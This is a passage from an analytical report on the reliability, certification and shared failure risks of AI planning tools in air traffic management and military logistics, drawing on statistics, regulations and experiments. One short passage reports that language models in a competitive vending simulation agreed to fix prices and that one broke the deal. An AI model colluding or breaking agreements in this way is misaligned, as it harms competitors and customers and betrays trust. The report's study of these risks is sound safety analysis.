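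Updates make it even harder to gather enough evidence. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, one installation would run each version for about 2,190 hours. Even a record with no failures would show only that the version's failure rate was below about one per 730 hours. The developer could count the earlier versions' hours only by arguing that the new version was no worse, which the testing alone would not prove.

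Even if all 180 of SMART's reroutes went well, the data would still be compatible with about one bad reroute in 60 (3/180, or 1.7%). This calculation also depends on several assumptions that SMART's published record does not establish.

The safety claim assumes that there were no failures, which the FAA's average saving cannot show. Someone would also have to define a failure in advance, for example as a reroute that delayed the flight or pushed a sector over its limit.

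The trials must also be independent. If one storm caused six reroutes and SMART misjudged the storm, all six could go wrong. If the 180 flights involved only 30 separate weather events (an invented number), the number of independent trials would be closer to 30, and the bound would be about 10%.

The trial conditions also have to match those in which the FAA will use the tool, and an autumn trial includes few of the thunderstorms common in summer. The 180 recommendations were not a fair sample of SMART's advice, because planners had already rejected the ones they disliked. At best, the bound applies to SMART and its reviewers together, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if the reviewers became less careful.

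Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, showed that direct testing would take impossibly long at the failure rates that life-critical systems need. Butler and Finelli also considered two alternatives. The first is to track how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate, but they found that this still required too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions and multiply the versions' failure rates together. This works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates would also take too much testing.

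*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines what a rational person should believe after a system completes a test without failure. If this person considered all failure rates equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without failure, the chance of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and about one chance in a thousand of another million. Anyone who is confident about the next million hours must already have been confident before the test, because of other evidence.

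Simulation can add to the evidence from operating hours, as it did for TCAS, the collision warning system described earlier. Its airline trials lasted about 2,100 hours. Even without a failure, they would have bounded the failure rate at only one in 700 hours. But TCAS follows explicit rules, so its developers could also simulate encounters chosen to cover the situations those rules must handle. Simulation is less useful for a language model, because testers know less about which situations will cause trouble.

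Nobody has proved a failure rate of one in ten million for conventional software by tracing its code. Tracing supports a judgement about quality and does not measure a failure rate, but it helps reviewers find faults before they cause an accident. Reviewers lose much of that help with a general-purpose model, and the same limit on testing still applies.

### Rules for learned software

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that traditional design assurance cannot be relied on to assure the safety of these systems. Current work on a replacement in Europe and the United States mostly concerns models trained for one task.

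EASA is the furthest along with binding rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act, and the specifications are meant to follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

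Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, AVweb reported. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation. These will probably include air traffic management, because the regulations EASA listed for possible amendment at the start of the project cover air traffic services and their ground equipment.

EASA's proposed guidance on AI goes further than its current rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released the third version of its AI concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance to advanced automation with no person present. SMART, as the FAA describes it, would rank much lower on EASA's scale, at the level where AI assists a person who makes the decision.

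*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, gives language models as an example of hybrid AI and lists flow management among the uses of AI in aviation. mefby reports that the concept paper allows off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical their function can be. The paper excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, and expects AI to be built for specific jobs in defined contexts.

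The concept paper is not binding, but it seems to leave room for a language model that does one defined job in an air traffic center. It leaves much less room for approving a model once and then using it for whatever comes up.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers software on aircraft and in ground systems for air traffic. The August 2025 draft of its first edition was limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers could use the draft only up to AL3, so it would not cover a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

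That first edition would not cover most current language models, because their developers usually train them to predict text and then adjust them with reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for the second edition. The draft also requires a "defined and bounded" set of models and data processing that engineers can assess as a single unit. A general-purpose service that its supplier keeps changing would be very unlikely to meet this requirement.

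The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In August, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) still cited the 2025 consultation draft, so publication may have been delayed. The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, which EUROCAE planned to cover in separate reports at the end of 2026. Until those reports are ready, a developer could follow the standard fully without showing that planners notice the model's mistakes or that attackers cannot manipulate it.

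The FAA (2024) released its own roadmap for AI safety in August 2024. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, and its introduction explains that it mainly covers AI in aircraft and in systems used in flight, so a ground planning tool is at best barely within its scope. One of its principles is to distinguish learned AI, which no longer changes, from learning AI, which continues to change during use. This distinction is useful, but a frozen language model and a small frozen network for predicting arrivals would both count as learned AI, even though the small network is far easier to specify and test.

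As of September 2026, none of these documents gave developers a finished route to approval for a general-purpose model in air traffic management. EASA's concept paper came closest, but only for less critical functions.

### Planning tools and the controllers behind them

The FAA and its supplier could reply that SMART doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in ten million hours. It proposes routes and departure times, people review its advice, and controllers keep the aircraft apart regardless of the plan.

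The reply is right that assurance levels depend on the harm a failure could do, and a poor departure time is much less dangerous than a poor instruction to turn. Lower targets also make testing useful again. If the FAA could accept one bad plan in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. At the pace of SMART's first 50 days, that would take a little over two years. National use or replaying past days with the data available at the time would be faster.

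EASA might ease the requirements for a tool that makes flying safer overall. mefby describes a proposal to lower the assurance level by one step if developers can show this benefit. The level could not fall below a set minimum, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. Present evidence would not support a reduction for SMART, because the FAA has published figures on time and fuel but none on safety.

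But the reply also assumes that controllers work equally well whatever the planning tool does. Flow management exists partly to keep their workload manageable. If the tool fails at that, the controllers who are supposed to catch its mistakes will be less able to do so.

A sector is the piece of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. The average number of aircraft in it equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay. If 60 aircraft enter per hour and stay for 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, the controller has 12 at a time. If 80 enter per hour because of a bad forecast, the number rises to 16. When the airport ahead cannot take them all, the controller has to put some into holding patterns, and the average stay grows, say to 18 minutes. The sector then has 24 aircraft, twice the original number, although the entry rate rose by only a third.

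The danger from advice that overloads controllers depends on how quickly their errors increase with workload. Suppose controllers make ten times as many serious errors per hour when overloaded, and bad advice overloads them in 5% of hours. The average error rate would then be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the normal rate, an increase of 45%. If overload only doubled their errors, the increase would be 5%. (These numbers are all invented.) A safety case for the planning tool therefore needs real figures for how often its advice overloads a sector and how much overload increases controllers' errors there.

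Controllers and their managers can also refuse more traffic, and in the worst case the FAA can order a ground stop. These measures make a large and obvious planning error less dangerous than one would estimate from the arithmetic alone. They help less if the forecast goes wrong only after the aircraft have taken off, since controllers must then handle whatever traffic arrives.

EASA allows a tool to go unqualified only if its output is fully and independently verified. Review by managers does not meet this condition for SMART's advice if they rely on the same weather information as SMART. EASA also cautioned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

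The reply therefore justifies weaker assurance for most of what SMART does, such as choosing between two routes that controllers can handle equally well, but not for the limit on how many aircraft the tool can send into a sector. That limit is simple enough to put in a separate program that checks each plan (a runtime monitor), and engineers could assure that program in the traditional way. They would still have to check that the capacity figure was right.

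### Why evidence from one use does not transfer to another

A model's failure rate depends on the requests it receives as well as on its software. Even if a government has good evidence about a model in flow management, that evidence may not hold for airlift or supply planning, because the same model would receive different requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model gives a bad plan for 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of unusual ones. In civil flow management, perhaps 1% of requests are unusual. The overall failure rate is then

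0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%.

At the start of a war, half of the requests to an airlift planner might be unusual, because of closed airfields, damaged aircraft and sudden demand. The rate becomes

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 10%.

The model is more than 30 times as likely to fail, even though nobody has changed it. Years of civil use would not have revealed the problem, because so few civil requests were difficult.

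The possible harm also differs between the two uses. Controllers and ground stops limit the damage from a bad flow plan, but there are no equivalent safeguards for a bad supply forecast, which could leave a base without fuel. The second agency therefore has to do its own hazard assessment and cannot simply adopt the first agency's assurance level. DO-278A would not determine the right level either, since RTCA wrote it for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management, not for ordering pumps or fuel.

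Some of the evidence for one tool would carry over to the other. If two tools share a component that reads weather data, tests of that component remain useful as long as its version and the data format are the same. A list of known faults and evidence that the supplier fixes them promptly are useful to both agencies. Each agency would still need to test the complete tool with its own data and staff.

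The same applies in the other direction. If NITMRE-Geo, the Air Force planning application from SMART's supplier, had an excellent record, the FAA would learn something about the company's engineering but little about whether SMART's advice overloads a sector near Washington on a stormy evening.

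## Theory and tests of shared failure

Agencies that use the same model share its faults, even though evidence that it is safe for one agency may not apply to another. How much a shared model adds to the risk depends on how often the agencies' failures coincide.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A system can have two copies, which engineers call channels, each able to do the whole job if the other fails. If each channel fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001).

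The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. It supposes that a share β of each channel's failures come from a cause that strikes the backup too. If p is the probability that one channel fails, then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The two channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 occasions, a hundred times the rate given by the simple multiplication. A third copy would hardly help, because in this model the shared cause disables it too.

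Risk analysts for nuclear power plants estimate such figures from decades of recorded failures, but AI planning tools are too new to have a comparable record. An agency would also need separate values of β for different types of failure. For two copies of one model in separate buildings, β may be low for outages but close to 1 for wrong answers, since both copies have the same flaws.

The same reasoning applies to functions that do different jobs. Suppose traffic flow, airlift and supply planning each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one day in a million. If half of each function's failures come from a component that all three share, they fail together on about 0.5% of days, or 5,000 times as often.

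The average number of failed functions is 0.03 per day in both cases. Sharing reduces the number of days with any failure from about 30 in 1,000 to about 20, but on five of those 20 days the government loses all three functions. Staff who could have covered for one failed tool may be unable to cover for three. If losing all three functions at once does ten times as much harm as losing one, the shared design causes about 65 units of harm per 1,000 days, compared with 30 for the independent design.

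### Programs written separately

These comparisons assume that separate systems fail independently. Engineers once hoped to come close to this with N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program run side by side and the majority answer is used.

Knight and Leveson (1986) reported the classic test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a small anti-missile program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

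Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

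Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one of the other students checked for only one of these cases. The students worked separately but made mistakes in the same places because those parts of the problem were hard.

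The experiment used short programs for one problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that calculations assuming independence can overstate the reliability of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless.

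A recent repeat of the experiment with AI coding tools supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometric error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

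Voting still helped, as the average program failed 387 times and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, averaging about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. This pattern suggests that voting removed isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one.

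### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can lower the overall quality of decisions even when that algorithm is more accurate than the separate ones it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a simple market in which two firms each hire one person.

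In their model, each of two firms can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Under two fairly natural conditions, some algorithm always exists that is more accurate than the evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall without it.

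In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to a firm. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and otherwise reverses the order. A shared algorithm does the same but is right 87% of the time. The two hires are worth an average of 10.7 in total if both firms use the algorithm, and about 10.96 if both use their own evaluators. Neither firm gets the best candidate when the algorithm is wrong, which happens 13% of the time, whereas two separate evaluators are both wrong only 4% of the time. Yet either firm would do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does.

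Something similar could happen if civil and military planners used the same ranking to choose from a few open routes around a storm. If the ranking was wrong, both would choose poor routes. The analogy is loose because the FAA and the Air Force are usually not competing for the same thing. The result also depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the alternatives. In the example above, an algorithm that was right 95% of the time would easily outperform them.

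Later theoretical work found less cause for concern about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves the question open for other models. We can learn little from either result about sudden failures, which matter more for a base waiting for fuel.

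### Different models, same mistakes

A government that buys language models from different companies may still end up with a monoculture, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

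Models from the same company shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers could therefore provide less diversity than the buyer expects.

The one-third baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that two people who had never met might also choose. But the cause of a shared error doesn't matter to someone relying on a second opinion.

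Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Hossain and colleagues convert this overlap into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

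n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Three judges count as three if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and as one if it is 1. For the three leading models ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

Two other papers measured error correlations in forecasting, which is closer to what planners do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions, although one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared copies of one model with a mixture of models. The table uses the same formula throughout.

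| Source | Group of models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three forecasters from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Ten copies of one forecaster | 0.68 | 1.4 |
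| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Ten forecasters using different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. On that evidence, three people would usually offer a wider range of opinion than three language models.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that if every pair of models is equally correlated, the group's error can stay above zero no matter how many models are added. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, even a very large group could cut the variance of the average error only to about half that of a single model. More capable models also made more similar errors.

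None of these experiments involved air traffic or supply planning, and the correlations vary considerably between tasks. The results make it hard to assume independence, but they don't provide a value of β that an agency could use in a safety case.

### Using a second model as a check

The obvious use for a second model is to review the first one's plans. A bad plan gets through if the first model makes a mistake and the second misses it:

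P(bad plan passes) = P(plan is wrong) × P(checker misses it, given that the plan is wrong).

Suppose that 1% of plans are wrong and that the checker catches 90% of errors in a general test. The agency would then expect one bad plan to get through for every 1,000 plans made. But the planner's real errors may come mostly from unusual storms that also confuse the checker. If the checker catches only half of them, five bad plans get through for every 1,000. The agency would have to test the checker on mistakes that the planner actually makes, and a good planner makes few of them.

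Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. An agency that used a language model to test candidate systems could therefore get both the scores and the ranking wrong.

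Having several models vote may not correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outnumbered by models that chose the same wrong option.

Hossain and colleagues mixed strong models with weaker ones, which shared fewer of their errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But diversity helps only if the added judges are good enough, and on that dataset the larger group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok.

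Using a different type of software does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that they made many of the same errors.

A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them is wrong and a person knows which case to check. Agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, since they may make the same mistake. For a simple limit such as the number of landings per hour, a runtime monitor is a better check because it is unlikely to share a language model's misunderstandings.

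### One forecast, three bad plans

Most of the failures so far were wrong answers, and a wrong answer can spread through several functions while every computer works normally. For example, a single system used for traffic flow, airlift and supply planning might predict at noon that storms around Boston will clear by 15:00, but the storms last until 21:00.

The flow tool forecasts that Boston can handle 40 landings an hour from 15:00 and releases flights to match, but the weather allows only 25. By 18:00, 45 more aircraft have set out for Boston than it can accept, and controllers have to hold or divert them.

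The airlift tool has meanwhile scheduled a 16:00 cargo flight to carry fuel pumps from a nearby air base to a base overseas. The aircraft can't take off in the storm. By the time the storm passes, the crew has been on duty too long to start the trip, so the flight is delayed until the next day.

The supply tool had counted those pumps as arriving in the morning, so it recommended sending the overseas base's last two spares to another unit, and an officer agreed. When a pump fails the next afternoon, the base has no replacement and a transport aircraft stays on the ground.

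Nothing crashed, so no fallback started. An airlift planner may even have asked the flow team when the weather would improve, heard "by 15:00", and taken this as confirmation, although both were reading the same forecast. The errors also came to light at different times, to controllers within hours and to the supply officer a day later, after the spares had gone.

Separate AI systems might not have prevented this. Both agencies might have bought the same weather forecast, and even two good forecasts can be wrong about the same storm. But if the airlift tool had predicted clearing at 19:00, the four-hour gap between the two predictions would have given someone a reason to call a meteorologist.

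A shared general-purpose model can also introduce its own errors. The original forecast might have given a 70% chance of conditions clearing by 15:00. If the model summarised this as "clear by 15:00", none of the three functions would receive the warning that conditions might not clear by then. A planner who saw the 30% risk might have kept the spares where they were.

### The case for sharing

The first advantage of sharing one system is that an agency can concentrate its effort. Three separate systems need three sets of engineers, tests and security reviews. The same people could examine a single system three times as thoroughly, although each function would still need its own safety case.

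In the earlier example, where each function failed 1% of the time, the shared system caused 65 units of harm per 1,000 days and independent systems caused 30. If half of the shared system's failures remained shared, cutting its failure rate to about 0.46% would make the two designs equally harmful. That seems achievable with extra care. But if losing all three functions did 100 times as much harm as losing one, the rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.06%, a seventeenfold improvement. The agency would need roughly 5,000 independent trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate was that low.

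Consistent data are another benefit. If the flow tool lists an airfield as opening at 15:00 and the airlift tool lists it as opening at 19:00, a cargo aircraft may receive a slot that it cannot use. Sharing one set of aircraft positions, closures and weather reports avoids such conflicts. It also lets a planner see civil and military flights together and keep them from all heading for the same gap in a storm.

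Repairs are simpler too. Once an engineer has corrected a fault in a shared system, every user gets the correction. With three systems, one agency may fix a problem that the others don't know they have. But a faulty update to a shared system also reaches everyone, unless the agencies install it at different times.

Knight and Leveson's results also strengthen the case for sharing. If separately built systems fail together anyway, a government loses less by combining them. The 5,000-fold increase calculated earlier assumes that separate systems fail independently. If 10% of their failures already had a common cause, all three would fail together on about 0.1% of days, and sharing would raise this to 0.5%. A fivefold increase is still serious, but a government might accept it in return for better testing and coordination.

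The balance of benefit and risk therefore differs between parts of the system. Sharing a record of where aircraft are brings large benefits, and staff can often spot errors in it because radar and pilots provide other evidence. Sharing the model that interprets forecasts and recommends what to do is harder to justify. Its mistakes can look reasonable in all three places, and people no longer have a second opinion that might lead them to question it.

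## Experiments with AI on traffic, supply and forecasting tasks

How much risk a shared model adds depends partly on how often AI gets each job wrong. Comparisons of shared and separate systems have so far used invented failure rates. Researchers have tested AI on parts of air traffic management, military logistics and weather forecasting, mostly in simulators and on archived weather data. Some of the models they tested are out of date, so the results are better evidence of how AI fails than of how often the newest models would fail.

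### Controlling aircraft

The most realistic air traffic test comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. The project built a digital twin, a detailed computer replica, of the airspace that London's area control centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time.

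In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used the same software to test two AI agents, neither of them a general-purpose model, on a version of the exam that NATS sets its new trainees. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up from interviews with controllers and instructors. Falcon is an optimiser that keeps adjusting flight paths to make them safer and shorter.

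Each agent controlled traffic in a fictional sector during three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched and wrote a report on each run, and a separate assessor gave the final grades. In January 2025 Falcon passed only in coordination, which means handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed, and Hawk did not pass in any category. The developers then changed Hawk's rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier. In August it passed in coordination, planning and controlling, but failed in safety again.

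The agents failed on safety even though they never let two aircraft get closer than the legal minimum of five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. An agent might let one aircraft climb towards another's height, planning to stop it two minutes later. This works in a simulator, but in real life another pilot might be talking on the frequency when the agent needs to send the second instruction. The assessor's comments on Hawk listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

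Neither agent had a loss of separation, so both would have scored perfectly on that measure alone. The result would still have been weak evidence, because 90 minutes without a loss rules out only rates above about two an hour.

The exam seems to be a fair measure of the skills it covers. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, and their scores agreed far more than chance would explain. They graded machines as consistently as people. But Carvell and colleagues left out radio communication and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. The exam also comes from the first course that NATS trainees take, so an agent that passed everything would still be far from qualifying for a licence.

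In January 2026, Project Bluebird was still aiming to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). A shadow trial would expose the agents to real traffic and weather without giving them control. However, once an agent would have turned an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the real traffic no longer shows what the agent's plan would have produced.

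Tests of language models have been less realistic. The idea of using them as air traffic agents dates back to at least 2024, when Andriuškevičius and Sun published a paper on it that *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) cites. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely language models reproduce the behaviour of human controllers in an operational dialogue. It also examined which automatic measures can replace expert judgment.

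Comparing only the wording would be a poor measure of safety. If the human controller said "descend and maintain flight level two four zero" and the model's output was "climb and maintain flight level two four zero", seven of the eight words would match despite a possibly fatal mistake. If the model instead solved the conflict by turning the other aircraft, very few words would match, even if its instruction was just as safe as the controller's.

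*AirTrafficGen* (2025) tested whether language models can work out which aircraft will get in each other's way. In one task, models had to write training scenarios in which no two aircraft interacted. Random placement produced an average of 1.2 to 1.8 interacting pairs per scenario. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged zero at four of the five scenario lengths and 0.1 at the fifth, while a small Qwen model did little better than random placement. But when asked for scenarios with 30 aircraft, Gemini succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Newer models would probably succeed more often, but an agency would still have to ask for the same plan many times to find out how often they fail.

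### Ordering supplies

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested language models many times on the same task, a classroom simulation from the 1960s called the beer game. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill.

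Players tend to turn small changes in demand into large swings at the factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. One cause is that they forget about orders already on the way. For example, if the base that waits three weeks for fuel pumps is four pumps short, it should order four extra once. A planner who looks only at the shelf will order four extra this week, next week and the week after, and end up with twelve extra pumps instead of the four it needed. The supplier sees three weeks of high orders and may increase its own orders by even more.

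Long and colleagues compared the models with teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without special help, Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut total costs by 77% relative to the students, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cut them by 33%. With better instructions, shared data and spending limits, the best setup saved 80%. Older models did much worse. Two of the models broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time.

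Costs varied widely between runs, even though each model played its 30 games of 25 weeks under identical conditions. GPT-5 mini's games cost 3,927 on average, but the worst cost 8,644, more than the average student team must have spent. Qwen's games cost 1,585 on average, and even the worst, at 2,847, cost less than the average student team's. Qwen therefore had both the lower average cost and the lower worst-case cost, but an agency choosing between the two models would have to test them on its own task to find out whether the same is true there.

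The differences between Qwen's runs grew over time and along the supply chain. The retailer's orders barely varied between runs, while the factory's varied a great deal. Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or even 100 answers each week and used the most common one, but this did not make the runs more alike. They attribute this to a flaw in how the model decides, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring orders in transit. As with the groups of programs that voted in earlier experiments, choosing the most common answer can't remove a mistake that most of the answers share.

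A spending limit worked better, because it stopped the models from panic buying and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Training a model on simulated supply chains, with the total cost as feedback, improved reliability most. A military agency would have to be careful with the limit, though, because a sudden order for three times the usual amount of fuel is probably a mistake in peacetime but may be correct on the first day of a war.

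Sharing current customer demand with every player reduced costs for all the models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped a weak model but made the more advanced ones do worse than with current demand alone. These results suggest that a language model may not always make good use of full information, although giving every planner that information is one argument for a shared system.

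*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found that language models playing the beer game ordered short-sightedly and produced a bullwhip effect, though their decisions were steadier than people's. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since a model's decisions can vary too much for an agency to rely on and still vary less than those of a group of students.

### A simulated year in business

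The beer game lasts 25 weeks and involves one decision a week. Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a longer test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds late deliveries and suppliers who act against the model's interests. Each model's score is the average of five runs.

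Leading models can now keep a simulated vending business going for the whole year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version of the test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which is not comparable with scores from the standard test, where a model has no rivals. The models also agreed to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had suggested.

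Five runs can show that a model is able to do the job, but not that it does so reliably. Even if all five went well, the model could still fail in up to 45% of years, because a model with that failure rate would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Profit is also a poor measure of how well a model would manage military supply. A vending business loses little profit when an unpopular snack runs out, but a base may need a part only twice a year and be unable to fly its aircraft without it.

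### Military planning against the clock

The US Air Force has compared AI with its own planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, when companies and military software developers spent two weeks building tools with the people who might use them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The experiments concern battle management, but the plans in the third had to account for fuel, timing and routes, as airlift plans do.

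In the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Department of War said two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people.

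At roughly 300 solutions per problem, a commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review them all. The department also said that a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. The large number of options is useful only if the software can also rank them well. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a speaker who was more cautious than the official press release on this experiment and wanted a human to decide whether a proposed action was the right one.

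In the third experiment, software proposed complete courses of action for tasks such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best system took less than a minute and that 97% of its plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

This compares the best machine with typical people. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans, but not how the others did. Picking the winner after seeing the results also inflates its score. Suppose ten equally good systems each produce a viable plan 90% of the time, and judges assess 30 plans from each (invented numbers). There is an 87% chance that at least one system will produce 29 or more viable plans, a score of at least 97%. The Air Force could check for this by testing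 the winning system on new problems.

The Air Force also judged the plans itself, in an experiment it had organised to promote this kind of software. The software may well be faster, since generous marking would not easily produce a gap between one minute and 19 minutes, but the Air Force's claim about the quality of the plans needs independent confirmation.

### Forecasting weather that has never happened before

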